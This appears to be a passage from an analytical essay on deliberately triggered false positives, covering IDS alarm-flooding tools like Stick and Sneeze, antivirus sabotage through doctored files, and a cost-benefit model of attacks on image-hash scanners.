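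Someone who wants a particular person convicted may well prefer to plant real images, since a forgery has to get past human review. Forgery is more useful for overloading reviewers, or for getting accounts suspended by services that don't review matches. The option of planting real images is therefore a reason to expect fewer forgeries aimed at convictions, but little reason to expect fewer of the other kinds.

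If every attacker chose planting, the false-positive rate would stay as low as the company claims, but innocent people would still face investigation for pictures someone else sent them.

The journalists' experience shows that some people will risk prosecution to frame others for this crime, so it is hard to believe that nobody would forge matches.

### Tools for flooding intrusion detectors

Network security has a longer history of deliberate false alarms. An intrusion detector watches network traffic and raises an alarm when a packet, a small unit of data, fits the pattern of a known attack. *An Achilles' Heel in Signature-Based IDS* (Patton, Yurcik and Doss, 2001) describes a program that could set off almost every alarm in Snort, a popular open-source detector. Snort's patterns were public, and the tested version judged each packet separately, without checking whether it belonged to a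 real connection, so the program only had to send packets that fitted the patterns.

Around the same time, Coretez Giovanni of Endeavor Systems wrote a similar tool called Stick. It used Snort's own rule files to generate matching packets and could cause more than 450 alarms in two seconds. An analyst who spent one minute on each would need seven and a half hours to check them. In *Fun with Packets*, Giovanni called this an attack on the people who read the alarms, because organisations hire only enough staff for a normal load. Giovanni also complained that designers considered false positives only "in the context of normal traffic", which is also a limitation of Apple's figure.

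Patton and colleagues describe several motives for causing false alarms. An attacker might want to hide a real break-in among them, make somebody else look responsible, or train administrators to ignore an alarm before carrying out a real attack that triggers it. Flooding a detector with false alarms also discredits its records as evidence. People who share abuse images could attack a scanner for this last reason, because if forgeries were common, a guilty user could more plausibly claim to be the victim of one.

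None of this shows how often anyone carried out such attacks. The FBI issued a warning, but Patton and colleagues wrote that it was hard to say whether anyone was exploiting the weakness yet. In a March 2001 post to a security mailing list, *IDS Stress Test Utility called 'Stick'*, the pseudonymous security curmudgeon noted that Stick's creators had apparently shared it only with makers of detectors. One of those companies had already developed two fixes.

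By August, though, anyone could download a comparable tool. *Sneeze v 1.0 released* (Bailey, 2001) announced a free false-alarm generator for testing Snort. Bailey and a colleague had written the generator on a single Friday. The episode is therefore better evidence of how quickly an attack can become easy than of how many people will use it.

### Sabotage of antivirus software

Antivirus companies have suffered attacks of this kind over several years. iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, which carried an August 2015 report by Reuters, describes how they worked. Someone inserted malicious code into a common, harmless file and sent the altered version anonymously to VirusTotal, which shares suspicious files among security companies. The companies correctly classified the altered file as dangerous, but their software then also blocked the original if it looked similar enough. Prokos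 and colleagues' attack on a list of image codes works in much the same way.

In March 2013, many Microsoft customers complained that the company's antivirus program had quarantined harmless printer code. Dennis Batchelder, who led Microsoft's malware research, traced the problem to an altered copy of the code in about six hours. His team later found thousands of good files that someone had altered to look malicious. AVG's former technology chief recalled waves of such files about four times a year for roughly four years. Avast found a large range of altered network drivers.

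Two anonymous former employees told Reuters that Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company, had secretly run such a campaign against its rivals for more than ten years. Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusation "meritless and simply false" and said an unknown attacker had caused false positives in its own products in 2012. Reuters had no evidence linking the company to the printer incident, and nobody has publicly identified the culprit. But Microsoft, AVG, Avast and Kaspersky Lab all agreed that somebody had been trying to cause false positives, so there is evidence of the attacks besides the former employees' story.

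Two open experiments help explain why the attacks spread so easily. They suggest that detectors copy one another's verdicts, which makes agreement among them weak evidence that a file is malicious. In an experiment that Kaspersky Lab made public in 2010, the company told VirusTotal that some harmless files were malicious, and within a week and a half as many as 14 other companies had flagged them too, according to iTnews. The head of its competitor Dr.Web told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that Dr.Web had sent slightly modified harmless files to a testing laboratory and said openly that they were clean. Seven products flagged them anyway, and a week later half of all the products did.

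These cases don't give a value of a for image scanners, because blocking a rival's customers from printing is much less serious than framing someone for child abuse and probably attracts different people. But the cases do show that a few attackers can affect many users, since a is the share of users targeted, not the number of attackers. If a single attacker's doctored file disabled a driver on a million of a billion computers, a would be 1 in 1,000.

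### Why the share of targets changes

The value of a also depends on the detector itself, because people are more likely to attack when an attack is cheap and a match has serious consequences. An attacker who weighs costs against benefits will try if

q × B > C,

where B is what a success is worth to them and C is the attack cost, including the risk of getting caught.

Suppose getting a rival's account closed is worth $1,000 to someone, and an attempt succeeds 1% of the time. An attempt is then worth $10 on average, so this person won't try if it costs $50 but will if it costs $5. The cost of an attack can fall that far within a few years, as it did for PhotoDNA.

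B depends on what happens after a match. An attacker gains almost nothing from a false warning on a child's phone, but may gain a great deal if a company closes the victim's account or calls the police. A scanner's reputation for accuracy also raises B, because if investigators believe it makes one mistake in a trillion, they will be slower to suspect a forgery, which makes a forgery more valuable to the attacker.

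Better safeguards can therefore reduce both q and a. If stricter review cut the success rate in the example from 1% to 0.1%, an attempt would be worth only $1, and the attacker who was willing to spend $5 would give up. Consistent with this, AVG's former technology chief said the bad files stopped coming after the company installed filters against them. But the attacks on other companies tapered off around the same time, so the filters may not have been the reason.

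Not every attacker makes this calculation. Avast's chief operating officer suspected malware writers who "wanted to have some fun" at the industry's expense, and better review might not deter such people. But many others would respond to the odds, so a company can't assume attacks will stay rare if it drops human review, makes the penalties harsher or moves its hash function onto users' phones.

The company could choose the highest value of a it considers plausible and work out how low q has to be. If attackers might target one person in 10 million, q must be at most 1 in 100,000 for attacks to add no more to the overall rate than accidents do at a published rate of one in a trillion. By the rule of three, showing that q is that low would take about 300,000 independent attempts by skilled attackers with no successes.
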